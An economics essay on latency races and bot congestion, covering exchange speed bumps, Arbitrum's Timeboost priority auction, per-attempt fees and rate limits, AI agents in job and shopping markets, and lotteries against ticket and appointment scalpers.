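IEX became an exchange in 2016. In *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (2018), Edwin Hu, an economist at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found no sign that this harmed the wider market, and he found some signs of improvement. But IEX handles only a few percent of US share trading, so its effect on the whole market is hard to detect.

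In September 2015, Toronto's Alpha exchange began delaying most incoming orders by one to three milliseconds. It exempted orders that met a minimum size and could only add to the order book. Market makers who used the exempt orders could cancel them while other traders' orders were still waiting.

This can hurt an investor who trades on several exchanges. Suppose three exchanges, including Alpha, each show 1,000 shares for sale at $10.02, and an investor's broker sends orders to all three at once. Two orders trade immediately while the third waits at Alpha. Market makers there see the two trades, conclude that a large buyer has arrived and cancel their offers. The investor gets 2,000 shares and has to pay more for the rest. The broker could try sending the Alpha order first, but the length of the delay is random, so it can't time the orders precisely.

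Studies disagree about how much harm Alpha's delay did. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that market makers on Alpha lost less to better-informed traders, but that those losses rose on other Canadian venues and the market as a whole became less liquid. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018), a Bank of Canada paper, found no effect on trading costs across the market. Alpha also changed its fees in the same redesign, which makes the effect of the delay hard to isolate. The harm to other venues is plausible but unsettled, and an exchange wouldn't find it from its own records alone.

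In 2019, Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, began using a selective delay for options on German and French shares, and it later extended the delay to other options. The design suits options because one move in a share price can make hundreds of option quotes stale at once. The extension is only weak evidence that investors gained, because Eurex earns fees from the trading it attracts.

In February 2020, the SEC rejected a proposal by the exchange company Cboe to delay some orders for US shares. Cboe's EDGA exchange would have waited four milliseconds before processing orders that would trade immediately, but processed new quotes and cancellations without delay. The SEC concluded that Cboe hadn't shown that the rule would avoid unfair discrimination.

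### Whether a displayed price is still an offer

Critics of selective delays say they let market makers withdraw offers that investors relied on. Supporters reply that a market maker can't see a delayed order and so can't cancel in response to it. That is true when the investor sends only one order, but the investor above also traded on two other exchanges, and those trades warned the market makers on the third. Supporters also argue that market makers who lose less to bots can offer everyone better prices. This holds if market makers compete hard enough to pass on the savings.

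IEX later found a compromise, an order type that the SEC approved in August 2020. The exchange reprices these orders by a published formula when quotes elsewhere suggest that the price is about to change. Their owners can't choose to back away from a particular buyer. According to IEX, the formula was active for less than two seconds a day in an average stock. Citadel Securities challenged the approval in court and lost in 2022.

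### How Timeboost sold a head start

Arbitrum processes transactions more cheaply than the main Ethereum blockchain and records the results there. Until April 17, 2025, it processed transactions in the order they arrived. When a token's price moved on a large exchange such as Binance, automated exchanges on Arbitrum kept offering the old price until someone traded against it, and many bots raced to make that trade.

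Transactions reach Arbitrum over public networks with unpredictable delays, so a faster connection helps less than it does on a stock exchange. Bots therefore sent many copies of a transaction, hoping that one would arrive early, and paid a fee for each copy that failed. Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, model this race. If delays are random, a trader's chance of winning equals its share of all the copies sent. When *N* equally good traders compete for a prize *V* and each copy costs *C*, the total is:

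copies sent = (*N* − 1) / *N* × *V* / *C*

Five traders competing for $100 with copies that cost 10 cents send 800 of them. They spend $80 on fees and keep $4 each.

Timeboost, Arbitrum's priority auction, let one trader get ahead of this race for a minute at a time:

1. Traders submitted sealed bids until 15 seconds before the minute began.
2. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. A sole bidder paid the reserve price, at first 0.001 ETH (a few dollars).
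3. For 60 seconds, Arbitrum processed the winner's transactions on arrival and held everyone else's for 200 milliseconds.
4. The payment went to the Arbitrum DAO, an organization whose token holders vote on how to run the network.

Timeboost was a selective delay that sold one exemption by auction. The delays at Alpha and Eurex helped traders who had posted stale prices, but Timeboost helped the bot that traded against those prices. People who supplied tokens to Arbitrum's automated exchanges kept losing money to such trades, and the auction could only change who received it.

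In Capponi and Zhu's model, the losing bidders send fewer copies because their chances are worse. The winner sends more than each loser, but the total falls. The operator already collected the $80 in fees. It now earns more than that from fees and the auction together, and each trader keeps less than $4. The model suggests that selling several equal head starts can reduce the number of copies further when there are many traders.

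### What changed after the launch

Capponi and Zhu tested these predictions by comparing Arbitrum with Base, Optimism, Polygon and Avalanche from February 17 to June 17, 2025. They looked for bursts of identical transactions from the same sender within two seconds and counted all but the first as repeats. After the launch, repeats on Arbitrum fell by about 0.70 standard deviations relative to the other networks, and the operator's revenue rose by about 0.73 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much a figure normally varies. In a separate comparison with Arbitrum's own past, repeats fell by 36% to 44%, depending on which other influences the analysis adjusts for.

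Some increase in revenue was almost certain, because the measure combined fees from failed repeats with auction payments, and Arbitrum had no auction before the launch. The auction brought in more than Arbitrum lost in fees, which is more informative.

Five networks are too few for the usual tests of statistical significance to be reliable. Only Arbitrum introduced an auction, so anything else that changed there that spring could explain part of the result. The timing of the launch probably also exaggerates the fall in repeats. As a check, Capponi and Zhu reran the analysis with a false launch date of April 2 and got a fall of 0.32 standard deviations. Together, this estimate and the original one imply that repeats were unusually common on Arbitrum in the two weeks before the real launch, when US tariff news was shaking markets. Compared with the weeks before those two, repeats fell by about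 0.54 standard deviations.

Capponi and Zhu report that traders without priority failed more often when they competed for an opportunity, as one would expect given their 200-millisecond delay.

Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, judge Timeboost much more harshly. Their study, since extended to April 13, 2026, covers 494,608 auctions. Thirty-two bidders won at least one, but the trading firms Selini Capital and Wintermute and the reseller Kairos together won 99.74%. Winners used their priority in only about 11% of the blocks (groups of transactions) processed during their minute, and 30.49% of priority transactions failed.

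Messias and Ferreira Torres conclude that Timeboost moved spam into the priority lane instead of eliminating it, but their figures support a milder conclusion. Failures fell from 13.83% of all transactions before the launch to 12.61% after it. Priority transactions made up only 4.5% of the total, and the failure rate among the rest fell to about 11.8%. The study has no comparison networks, so it can't show how much of this improvement came from Timeboost.

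The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. A transaction can fail without being a duplicate, for example if another trade has just changed the price, so duplicates can fall while many transactions still fail. Ordinary transactions may also have failed less often overall even if traders without priority did worse in direct contests.

### Why the price of priority collapsed

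An auction is meant to give priority to whoever can earn the most from it, so having few winners isn't necessarily a failure. But the winner pays what the runner-up bids, so the operator needs at least two strong bidders to get a high price. One trader who had given up on Timeboost wrote that competing with Wintermute was "impossible", because Wintermute had enough capital to make far more trades in its minute of priority and so could afford to bid more.

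Bidders also had to guess what a minute of priority would be worth before it began. Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *TimeBoost*, compared bids from August 2025 with estimated trading profits. The correlation between winning bids and profits in the following minute was 0.32 for Wintermute and 0.26 for Selini, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was much higher over longer periods, so the firms were better at recognizing busy half hours than busy minutes. That month the two firms paid about $579,000 for priority and earned an estimated $1.1 million to $2.1 million with it, depending on whether the estimate includes losing trades. The DAO therefore received about a quarter to a half of the profits.

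Kairos offered a way to avoid the guesswork. It bought whole minutes of priority and resold access one transaction at a time, after traders had seen an opportunity. On February 12, 2026, Wintermute and Selini largely stopped bidding against each other and began using Kairos. Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution*, followed what happened next:

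| Period in 2026 | Reserve price | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 1 to 12 | 0.001 ETH | Wintermute and Selini won 98% of auctions, and the price was typically 62.7% of the top bid |
| February 12 to 18 | 0.001 ETH | Kairos won 99.6%, usually paying just above the reserve price |
| February 18 to 25 | 0.0075 ETH | Only 194 auctions in the week received any bid |
| February 25 to March 12 | 0.001 ETH | Kairos won 78%, and the price was typically 14.8% of the top bid |

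Öz and colleagues found little sign that resale made priority more useful by passing it among many traders within the same minute. The same two firms still did most of the trading, and total trading profits stayed about the same, while the DAO's share fell. The researchers saw no evidence of an explicit agreement between the two firms, but the firms wouldn't have needed one to avoid bidding against each other if both bought access from Kairos.

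For about seven hours on the night of February 17, an unknown bidder bid 0.00397 ETH in every auction, just below Kairos's usual 0.004. It rarely won, but its bids made Kairos pay almost four times the reserve price.

Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum's software, tried to fix the Timeboost auction before proposing to end it. Its *Announcement of Dynamic Reserve Price Change* (2026) set out a plan to recalculate the reserve price every minute from April 27. It made the proposal to end Timeboost in June, in *Transition Arbitrum One ordering policy to Priority Gas Auctions* (2026). In the discussion that followed, the advisory firm Entropy estimated that Timeboost had earned about $7.46 million since its launch but was now bringing in only about $2 million a year. Entropy also found that 87% of arbitrage between exchanges on Arbitrum and about 98% of liquidations bypassed the priority lane.

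Arbitrum replaced Timeboost on its main network on September 23, 2026, according to its *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61*. The network now collects transactions for 125 milliseconds and then processes them in order of the priority fee each sender offers, as Arbitrum's *Introduction to PGA (Priority Gas Auctions)* explains. Traders pay for priority one transaction at a time, so they no longer have to predict what it will be worth over a whole minute.

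Transactions that don't fit into a round move up the queue. After each round, their priority rises by a quarter of the priority of the last transaction processed. At that rate, a transaction with no priority fee catches up after about four rounds, or half a second, and its sender still pays nothing extra.

Arrival time breaks ties between equal fees, so some racing may return. Capponi and Zhu note that bots on other networks with this kind of rule often send duplicates with no priority fee instead of bidding. Nobody appears to have measured whether this is happening on Arbitrum yet.

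### When to delay and when to sell priority

A delay makes sense where sellers post prices that can go stale and will cut their prices if bots stop exploiting the stale ones. It must be longer than the sellers' disadvantage in reaction time. Suppose a hotel's AI agent takes 20 seconds to raise its rates after a concert announcement, and a booking bot takes one second to react. The booking site would have to hold each booking for more than 19 seconds before confirming it. Most travelers could tolerate that wait, but the hotel might use it to back out of bookings whenever rooms were selling well. The site can prevent this by hiding pending bookings from the hotel. It could also ask the hotel for a pricing rule in advance and apply the rule itself, as IEX does with pegged orders. The site could apply the rule in milliseconds, so the delay could be much shorter.

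When a seller deliberately keeps the price low, as concert promoters often do, no delay removes the gain from buying at that price. Delaying every buyer equally leaves the fastest bot first, and a random delay favors whoever submits the most requests.

Selling priority is worth considering where the operator can't remove the prize and traders are wasting a lot of money racing for it. It needs several bidders of similar strength, because with only two the price can collapse once they find a way not to compete. Selling priority for short periods, or pricing it separately for each order, reduces bidders' guesswork and the advantage of having more capital. What the buyer will do with the head start also matters. A rental site that sold one company's AI agents the first look at every new apartment would earn money, but other companies' customers would lose apartments they might have wanted more.

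A failing speed bump may look successful to the exchange that runs it, because market makers there lose less. The operator should check how often large orders are filled for fewer shares than the screen showed, and whether offers disappear just after trades on other exchanges. It also needs data from those exchanges to see whether their spreads widen when the speed bump is introduced.

In a priority auction, the most useful figure is the price paid as a share of the winning bid. If that share falls while the winners' trading profits hold steady, competition is weakening even though priority is as valuable as before. The number of bids can be misleading. After February 25, Wintermute, Selini and Kairos all bid in 85% of Timeboost's auctions, far more often than before, but Wintermute and Selini usually bid close to the reserve price. The operator should also count failed and duplicate requests,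 because if those don't fall, traders are still racing each other despite paying for priority.

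## Rate limits, fees per attempt and identity checks

Bots on Arbitrum kept sending duplicate transactions even while Timeboost was selling priority, because an extra copy cost little and might win. Each sender considers only its own costs, but the operator has to process every copy. Job seekers with AI agents have the same incentive to send extra applications. An operator can limit the number of attempts, charge for each one or check the identity of whoever is making them.

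### Why cheap attempts multiply

Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, model bots that send transactions to a blockchain without knowing whether there is anything to gain. Suppose a customer's trade creates a price gap worth $1, and the network processes transactions in random order. The first bot transaction after the customer's trade collects the dollar. If bots send *S* transactions, the trade is equally likely to fall in any of *S* + 1 places among them, and the bots miss out only if it comes last. Each transaction therefore earns an average of $1 / (*S* + 1). Bots keep adding transactions until that equals the cost of sending one:

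attempts = prize ÷ cost per attempt − 1

Bots send 99 transactions when each attempt costs one cent and 19 when each costs five cents. Their total spending hardly changes, from 99 cents to 95, and they break even either way. A fee therefore reduces the load on the network and gives the operator most of the prize, but bots still spend that much competing for it.

*Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues, 2025) studied bots that look for price differences between automated exchanges. In early 2025, these bots used 51% of all computing on Base and 55% on Optimism, two low-fee networks built on Ethereum, but paid only 23% and 17% of the fees. The bots made a trade 6.3% of the times they checked an exchange on Base and 12% of the times on Optimism. One bot on Optimism sent the same instructions nearly eight million times and traded about once per thousand attempts.

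Some bots make so many attempts that they lose money. *There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2026) reports almost 1.4 billion transactions that changed nothing except to pay a fee. They made up 37% of transactions on Base, 24% on Optimism and 2.6% on Ethereum itself. Most of the bots that searched for price gaps this way on Base and Optimism lost money once the cost of these transactions was included. Anyone who keeps a full copy of Base also has to store these transactions. That copy takes up 9 terabytes, compared with 3.5 for Ethereum, which is eight years older.

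Low fees seem to be the main cause. *First-Spammed, First-Served* (Gogol, Schneider and Tessone, 2025) found that the share of transactions that failed rose from about 5% to more than 10% after an upgrade in March 2024 cut fees on these networks to less than a cent. Bots rarely paid for priority, probably because on the fastest networks a rival's transaction may go through before a higher fee can make a difference.

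### What employers lose

Recruiters are also processing more job applications per hire, about 291 now compared with roughly 100 in early 2021, according to the recruiting firm Ashby (Walker, 2026, *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*). The ease of applying probably explains only part of this increase, because the ratio also rises when companies hire fewer people. LinkedIn's chief executive says job seekers are sending just 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*).

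Employers lose information as well as time. Writing a good application used to take effort, so a tailored letter was a sign that the applicant was able and interested. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the value of tailoring on Freelancer.com, where workers bid between $30 and $250 for small coding jobs. Before AI writing tools spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26. Afterward, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job.

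Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market where applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Total welfare fell by only 1%, partly because wages fell and workers no longer spent time writing applications. The most able workers were therefore harmed much more than the market as a whole, at least for small jobs like these.

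Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a cover-letter tool that an online labor platform gave to some of its workers. The correlation between cover-letter tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers began relying more on work histories. Relying on work histories is sensible, but it makes a first job harder for newcomers to get.

### Why adding capacity may attract more attempts

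After the 2024 upgrade, Base repeatedly raised the amount of computing its blocks could hold. Wang and colleagues estimate that by June 2025, speculative bots were using 184 times as much computing as on the day of the upgrade, and everyone else 11 times as much. The bots started from a much lower level, but they took about half of the capacity added through early 2025.

From January 2024 to June 2026, each 1% increase in Base's capacity was associated with 1.64% more computing by bots. This is only a correlation, and Base may have expanded because demand was already growing. But when Base reduced its capacity target by 29% in June 2025, computing by bots fell by 34% over the next month and other use fell by 24%.

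In the model, extra block capacity lowers the price of a transaction, which makes more speculative attempts worth sending. The genuine users still priced out are those who value a transaction least, so genuine users take a smaller share of each further increase. In Wang and colleagues' illustrative example, genuine users take about 68% of a small increase when a block holds 1,000 units, but only 32% when it holds 1,300. Beyond 1,330 units, every transaction worth sending at the minimum price already fits, so any further capacity stays empty.

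An employer that buys AI screening software also adds capacity to read applications, but applicants who learn that long-shot applications now get read have a reason to send more of them.

Ethereum keeps most failed attempts out of its blocks by testing transactions first and dropping those that would fail. Wang and colleagues point out that bots can then flood whoever does the testing, who may also need a rate limit.

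### How rate limits work

A rate limit caps how many requests one sender can make in a given time. Many sites use a method called a token bucket. Suppose each account has a bucket that holds 10 tokens and gains one a second until full. Each request uses one token, and the site refuses requests when the bucket is empty. A customer can open 10 pages at once, as people sometimes do, but can't make more than 70 requests in the first minute.

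The site also has to decide what counts as one sender. If it counts accounts, a limit of one request a second still lets someone with 500 accounts send 500 requests a second. If it counts IP addresses, a bot operator can rent more of them, while honest customers whose agents run in the same data center may have to share one limit. Card and phone numbers are harder to get, but ticket brokers have allegedly collected those in bulk too.

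The strength of a rate limit therefore depends on how much another identity costs. If an extra account costs $5, as some Ticketmaster accounts allegedly did, and brings in $50, a stricter limit mainly leads a broker to buy more accounts.

A platform can instead cap how many attempts each recipient gets, so that extra accounts don't raise the total. In a field experiment on an online labor market, Horton, Vasserman and Watt (2024), *Reducing congestion in labor markets*, gave some jobs a soft cap on applicants that employers could remove with one click. Applications to those jobs fell by 11%, with no discernible effect on the chance of a hire or the quality of the match. This is good evidence that many applications add nothing for the employer. But a cap that fills in order of arrival favors the fastest applicants, and AI agents could fill it seconds after a job appears.

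### Fees per attempt: Base and Canada

Base introduced a minimum fee on December 5, 2025, and raised it four times by February 20, 2026. Wang and colleagues found that speculative bots' share of computing fell from 27% to about 10% over that period. The bots' computing fell by 40% after the fee was introduced and by 55% after the first increase, while other use grew. The bots' computing then rose by 104% and 48% after the next two increases, perhaps because volatile prices created more opportunities, and fell by 20% after the last.

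The final minimum was 25 times the first, so the formula implies that attempts should have fallen by about 96% if the prize and all other costs had stayed the same. They fell by far less. Bots also pay other charges, which the minimum doesn't affect. On Arbitrum, doubling the minimum fee in January 2026 reduced the bots' share only from 21.5% to 20%. Fees do seem to discourage cheap attempts, but the formula predicts the size of the effect poorly.

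Canada's experience with message fees was less encouraging. Stock exchanges usually let traders cancel and resubmit orders for free, as Capponi and Zhu note. On April 1, 2012, Canada's market regulator began charging its members for every message they sent to an exchange, including cancellations. *Canadian Regulation Fees Spark Debate* (Flanagan, 2012) reports that the regulator wanted its charges to reflect what drove its costs. Traders didn't know at first how large the fee would be, according to Tinbergen Institute's *Erasmus Finance Seminars* (2013).

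The fee reduced traffic. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, found that the number of trades, quotes and cancellations fell by 30%. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) found a drop of about 20% in messages from high-frequency firms. But investors paid for it through wider spreads. Malinova and her co-authors have published different estimates of the cost:

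| | 2013 version | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Spread across the market | Up 9% | Up 13% |
| Retail investors' cost of trading immediately | No change | Spreads they paid up 9% |
| Institutions' cost of trading immediately | Up | Up almost 29% |

The journal version, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, also reports that retail investors had 30% fewer immediate orders filled. Both versions find that spreads widened and institutions paid more, so those results are more reliable than either finding about retail investors.

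This is probably because market makers update their quotes less often when each message costs money, and widen the spread to cover the extra losses on stale quotes. The fee on Base applied mostly to failed searches, which were of no use to anyone else, while the Canadian fee also applied to messages that kept prices accurate. An exchange could try charging only for failed attempts to trade, but an investor whose order arrived a moment too late would also pay.

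### Order-to-trade limits, deposits and pay-per-crawl

An order-to-trade limit restricts how many orders a trader can send for each trade. EU rules require exchanges to set one. IIROC, the Canadian regulator, used the ratio of orders to trades to identify a group of unusually active traders to study. The limit doesn't affect most investors, but it can restrict market makers, who often cancel orders for good reasons. A bot can lower its ratio by making tiny trades it doesn't need.

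A refundable deposit charges senders for the attempts they abandon. Suppose a restaurant takes $20 for each booking and keeps it if nobody comes. A diner who misses one booking in 50 pays an average of 40 cents per booking, while someone who books five tables and uses one loses $80. A reseller who finds a buyer for every table loses nothing. The deposit also ties up money, which matters most to people who have little of it.

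Websites can charge AI agents by the page. In 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, introduced pay-per-crawl, a service that lets a site respond to a program's request with a price. The program can then repeat the request and agree to pay. Shahidi and colleagues see this as a way to make agents pay for the costs they impose on others. At a tenth of a cent per page, an agent that reads 200 pages to find a cheap flight would spend 20 cents, probably less than it saves. At 10 cents per page, the same search would cost $20, so the agent might stop comparing prices.

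| Remedy | Who bears the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per message | Frequent senders, then their customers through worse prices | It also charges for useful updates |
| Order-to-trade limit | Market makers and others who often cancel | Traders can make pointless trades to stay within it |
| Refundable deposit | People who cancel, and honest users short of cash | Resellers who complete every purchase pay nothing |
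| Pay-per-crawl | The agent's maker or its customers | It can discourage comparison shopping |

Fees are a particular problem in hiring. At $1 per application, an unemployed person who needs to send 100 would pay $100. A platform could instead give each applicant a few free signals of special interest. The American Economic Association lets each new economist send such a signal to two employers. *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on a market-based version. A free allowance treats rich and poor applicants alike, but only if nobody can claim it twice.

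### What an AI agent can prove about itself

An ordinary log-in proves very little. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a person can log in and then start an agent, and can open another account if the site bans the first. Newer schemes prove different things:

| Scheme | What it proves | Privacy cost | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed requests | Which company's software sent the request | Low, since the user can stay anonymous | OpenAI began signing requests from ChatGPT's agent in 2025 |
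| Payment-network credentials | A cardholder has authorized the agent to pay | The network can link a customer's purchases | Visa and Mastercard announced schemes in 2025 |
| Proof of personhood | The holder is one unique person | Can be high if it requires a body scan | World reported more than 10 million verified people by mid-2025 |

An agent's maker can sign each request by attaching a code that only its secret key can produce, which the shop checks against a published key. This stops a checkout bot from posing as ChatGPT. But the shop still can't tell whether a thousand signed requests come from a thousand customers or from one customer who wants a thousand pairs of shoes. The maker could attach a different pseudonym for each customer, which would let the shop set a limit per person without learning any names. The shop would then have to trust the maker to stop customers from opening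 extra accounts.

Payment credentials typically give an agent its own card token with spending limits. These credentials help prevent fraud and unauthorized purchases, but one person can hold several cards. They also apply only at checkout, which is too late to stop an agent from reloading a page all day, and they don't help when appointments are free.

Proof of personhood comes closest to making a per-person limit work. World, the best-known project, scans a person's iris to check that they haven't registered before, then lets them prove this to a website without giving their name. Shahidi and colleagues think such systems can block multiple accounts while preserving privacy, but only after mass adoption and a large reorganization of existing systems. Some governments object to the scans, and in 2024 Spain's data protection agency ordered World to stop collecting them there. People could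 also rent out their verified identities, as some Ticketmaster users allegedly sold their accounts. Renting an identity would probably cost more than buying an account, since each person has only one to offer, but some people would still rent theirs out.

Shops can't yet rely on agents to identify themselves in any of these ways. Most agent orders on Forter's network go through the store's ordinary pages, and a shop that refused all unsigned traffic would turn away its human customers too. Angelo (2026), in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*, reports that Cheq, a company that verifies shopping agents, saw agent traffic grow a hundredfold over 45 days, though the traffic started from a very low level and Cheq profits from concern about agents.

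### How to set a limit or a fee

Suppose a booking site wants to stop agents from flooding it with requests for popular restaurant tables. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Measure honest use.** The site should look at customers who usually keep their bookings and count their failed requests as well as successful ones. If 99% of them never make more than 20 requests a minute, a limit of 30 will rarely stop them.
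2. **Estimate the prize.** If a table resells for $50 and each attempt costs a hundredth of a cent, the formula predicts about 500,000 attempts. Agents will probably run out of time before they send that many, but the figure shows that the cost of attempts isn't holding them back. A fee of 50 cents would reduce the prediction to 99.
3. **Find out what another identity costs.** If an extra account gives its owner a one-in-20 chance at a $50 table, it is worth $2.50 each time. An account that costs $5 pays for itself after two tries, so the site has to make accounts more expensive or ban bad ones before they can try many times.
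4. **Charge for the attempts that do harm.** A fee should at least cover the cost of handling a request. The site could charge for abandoned bookings and leave ordinary searches free.
5. **Test the change on some restaurants first.** The site should choose them at random and compare them with the rest. Base changed its fee for everyone five times in 11 weeks, which makes it hard to tell what each step did.
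6. **Add capacity only while honest customers use most of it.** Wang and colleagues suggest choosing a minimum share, such as 60%, and stopping when genuine users take less than that of the latest addition.

A rate limit is too loose if failed and duplicate requests keep growing faster than completed bookings. Another warning sign is a large group of accounts that all stay just below the limit, especially if they are new or share payment details. If the site adds servers and failed requests fill them, it needs to charge a higher fee per attempt instead of adding more.

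A limit is too strict if long-standing customers start failing to book, or if most people who appeal against a block turn out to be genuine. The site should separately check how the limit affects people who share an internet connection or use assistive software, since their traffic can look automated. If it charges a fee per attempt, it should also watch for sellers updating their prices less often or charging more, as market makers did in Canada.

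Many of the people a site wrongly blocks will never complain, so it needs to let a random sample of suspicious requests through and see what happens. Employers rarely do this with applicants they reject. Cawley (2026), in *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, reports a survey in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they had mistaken for AI. The share of applicants affected could be much smaller, since the 90% is a share of recruiters. But in a survey that Walker cites, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't screening out qualified people.

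## Lotteries, higher prices and resale limits for scarce goods

Rate limits and identity checks make each purchase attempt more expensive for a reseller, but they don't change the gap between the original price and the resale price. If a $100 ticket resells for $250, resellers still compete for the $150 difference. The seller could raise the price and collect that money itself. It could also keep the price at $100 and either hold a lottery, so that speed no longer helps, or stop buyers from reselling at a profit.

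### Ticketmaster's auctions

In 2003, Ticketmaster began letting artists auction some of their best seats. Fans bid an amount per ticket. The highest bidders got the front row, the next highest got the second row, and each winner paid their own bid.

Bhave and Budish studied 576 concerts on 22 tours that used these auctions in 2007. They compared the auction prices with the fixed prices the same seats would otherwise have had, and with eBay resale prices for tickets in the same row. The average ticket would have cost $145 at the fixed price and resold for $136 more. At auction, the average price was $274, only $6 below the resale value, so about 96% of the resale markup went to the original seller. The auctions in the data raised $16.9 million, compared with the $8.5 million that fixed prices would have raised.

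Bidders who had won at least ten auctions, a group that probably included many brokers, still gained an average of $19 a ticket, while other bidders gained about $2. About 5% of winning bids for the best seats were at least 50% higher than necessary, and inexperienced bidders made nearly all of those. Bhave and Budish suggest charging everyone in a row the same price, which would also spare an AI agent from guessing what others will bid.

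This is strong evidence that an auction can remove most of a reseller's profit. But the auctions covered only a small number of seats at each concert, in the sections where underpricing is usually worst, so the results may not hold for a whole stadium.

Ticketmaster's auctions had nevertheless almost disappeared by 2012. Bhave and Budish can only guess why. Fans may prefer the convenience of a fixed price, and many people find auctioning concert seats distasteful. Ticketmaster had also expanded into resale, where it earned fees on tickets that brokers sold.

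In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Market design and live events* (2023), Budish added that some fans lose from auctions. If a ticket has a face value of $50 and a resale value of $200, a fan who would have got it for $50 must pay $200 in an auction. A fan who would have bought from a reseller pays about the same as before. Most of the gain goes to the artist, although brokers also waste less time and money competing for tickets.

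Sellers can get much of the same result by setting fixed prices closer to resale values. The producers of the musical *Hamilton* used resale prices to set a top ticket price of $895. In 2017, all 30 Major League Baseball teams varied their prices by game, and on average a team's most expensive game cost 2.2 times as much as its cheapest.

### Registered-fan sales and sneaker draws

In a registered-fan sale, such as Ticketmaster's Verified Fan, people sign up in advance. Ticketmaster screens out registrations that look like bots or brokers and sends access codes to some of the rest. About 3.5 million people registered for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour in 2022, and roughly 1.5 million received codes. The codes only let them into the sale, where they still had to compete for seats.

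Some sneaker draws give faster buyers no advantage. In Nike's SNKRS app, for example, customers can enter a draw during a short window, and the company picks the buyers at random, regardless of when in the window they entered.

Speed no longer matters in such a draw, but the number of entries does. Suppose a company sells 1,000 pairs of sneakers by lottery, each pair would resell for $100 more than it costs, and 10,000 people enter once each. A reseller also enters, using many accounts:

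expected pairs = 1,000 × reseller's accounts ÷ (10,000 + reseller's accounts)

With 10,000 accounts, the reseller has half the entries and expects to win 500 pairs, for a gain of $50,000. If each account costs $2.50, the reseller spends $25,000 on accounts and keeps the other $25,000.

At that price, 10,000 is also the most profitable number of accounts. One more account would add an average of only a fortieth of a pair, worth $2.50, because it would reduce the chances of the reseller's other accounts. The first account is the most valuable, with nearly a one-in-ten chance of a $100 gain, but even it would lose money on average if accounts cost $10.

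| Cost per account | Most profitable number | Pairs the reseller expects | Reseller's profit | Each fan's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | about 21,600 | 684 | $46,800 | 3.2% |
| $2.50 | 10,000 | 500 | $25,000 | 5% |
| $5 | about 4,100 | 293 | $8,600 | 7.1% |
| $10 | none | 0 | $0 | 10% |

Competition among resellers makes things worse for fans. At $2.50 an account, many small resellers would keep adding accounts until they had about 30,000 between them. They would win 750 pairs and spend their whole $75,000 gain on accounts.

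These are costs per draw, so a $10 account that lasts for ten draws counts as $1. Popularity helps fans here because more genuine entries lower each reseller account's chance of winning. With 100,000 fans in the draw, an account would stop being profitable at a cost of $1 per draw.

Identity checks can't stop real people from entering once each just to resell. In this example, entering is free and worth $10 on average, so it makes sense for anyone who doesn't mind the trouble. An AI agent that enters every draw for its user would remove that trouble. If 90,000 resellers joined the 10,000 fans, each fan's chance would fall from 10% to 1%.

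### Why drawing lots works for appointments

Lotteries work much better for appointments, because the office can check who turns up. Under first-come booking, scalpers get around that check by canceling slots held in fake names and instantly rebooking them for customers. They charged up to $500 for visa appointments at German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. Releasing canceled slots after a delay didn't help, because the scalpers' bots still found them first.

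The German Foreign Office asked economists for help, and Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2019) responded with *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems*, an earlier version of the 2021 paper. They propose that an office collect requests for a day or so, accept only one per identity, and draw lots if requests outnumber slots. A canceled slot goes into the next draw, so a scalper can't pass it to a customer.

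Suppose 400 people apply for 100 slots. Each has a 25% chance, whether they apply themselves or pay a scalper to do it. If the scalper adds 600 invented names, the chance falls to 10% for everyone, including the scalper's customers. The invented names win most of the slots, but the scalper can't sell those. Customers therefore gain nothing by paying.

The system needs both the draw and the rule on cancellations. If bookings were still first come, first served, a scalper could sign up customers beforehand and book in their real names. If the office held a draw but didn't check names, a scalper could enter many times and sell whatever they won.

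A scalper might also threaten to flood the draw with applications unless somebody pays. In the model, this is worthwhile only if one customer's payment covers the cost of the whole operation, a condition Hakimov and colleagues consider unrealistic. A small fee per application would make the threat expensive to carry out.

They tested the system on 240 people in Berlin, in groups of one scalper and five appointment seekers. Each group had four slots per round, and either three or five of the seekers needed one. A slot was worth 50 to 100 points to a seeker. The scalper could pay 150 points to enter the market and then set a price. Once participants had some experience, the results were:

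| Booking system | Seekers | Scalpers who entered | Scalpers' average profit per round | Seekers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 79% | 23 points | 37 points |
| First come, first served | 3 | 47% | −20 points | 55 points |
| Lottery | 5 | 20.5% | −23 points | 69 points |
| Lottery | 3 | 7.5% | −10 points | 74 points |

(The seekers' gains are adjusted for the number of slots available.)

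In the lottery with five seekers, 29 of the 40 scalpers entered the first round, but only six entered the last. Two of their 137 attempts under those conditions made a profit.

Under first-come booking, slots tended to go to people who valued them more than lottery winners did, because scalpers sell to those who will pay most. Seekers still did better under the lottery because they didn't have to pay scalpers.

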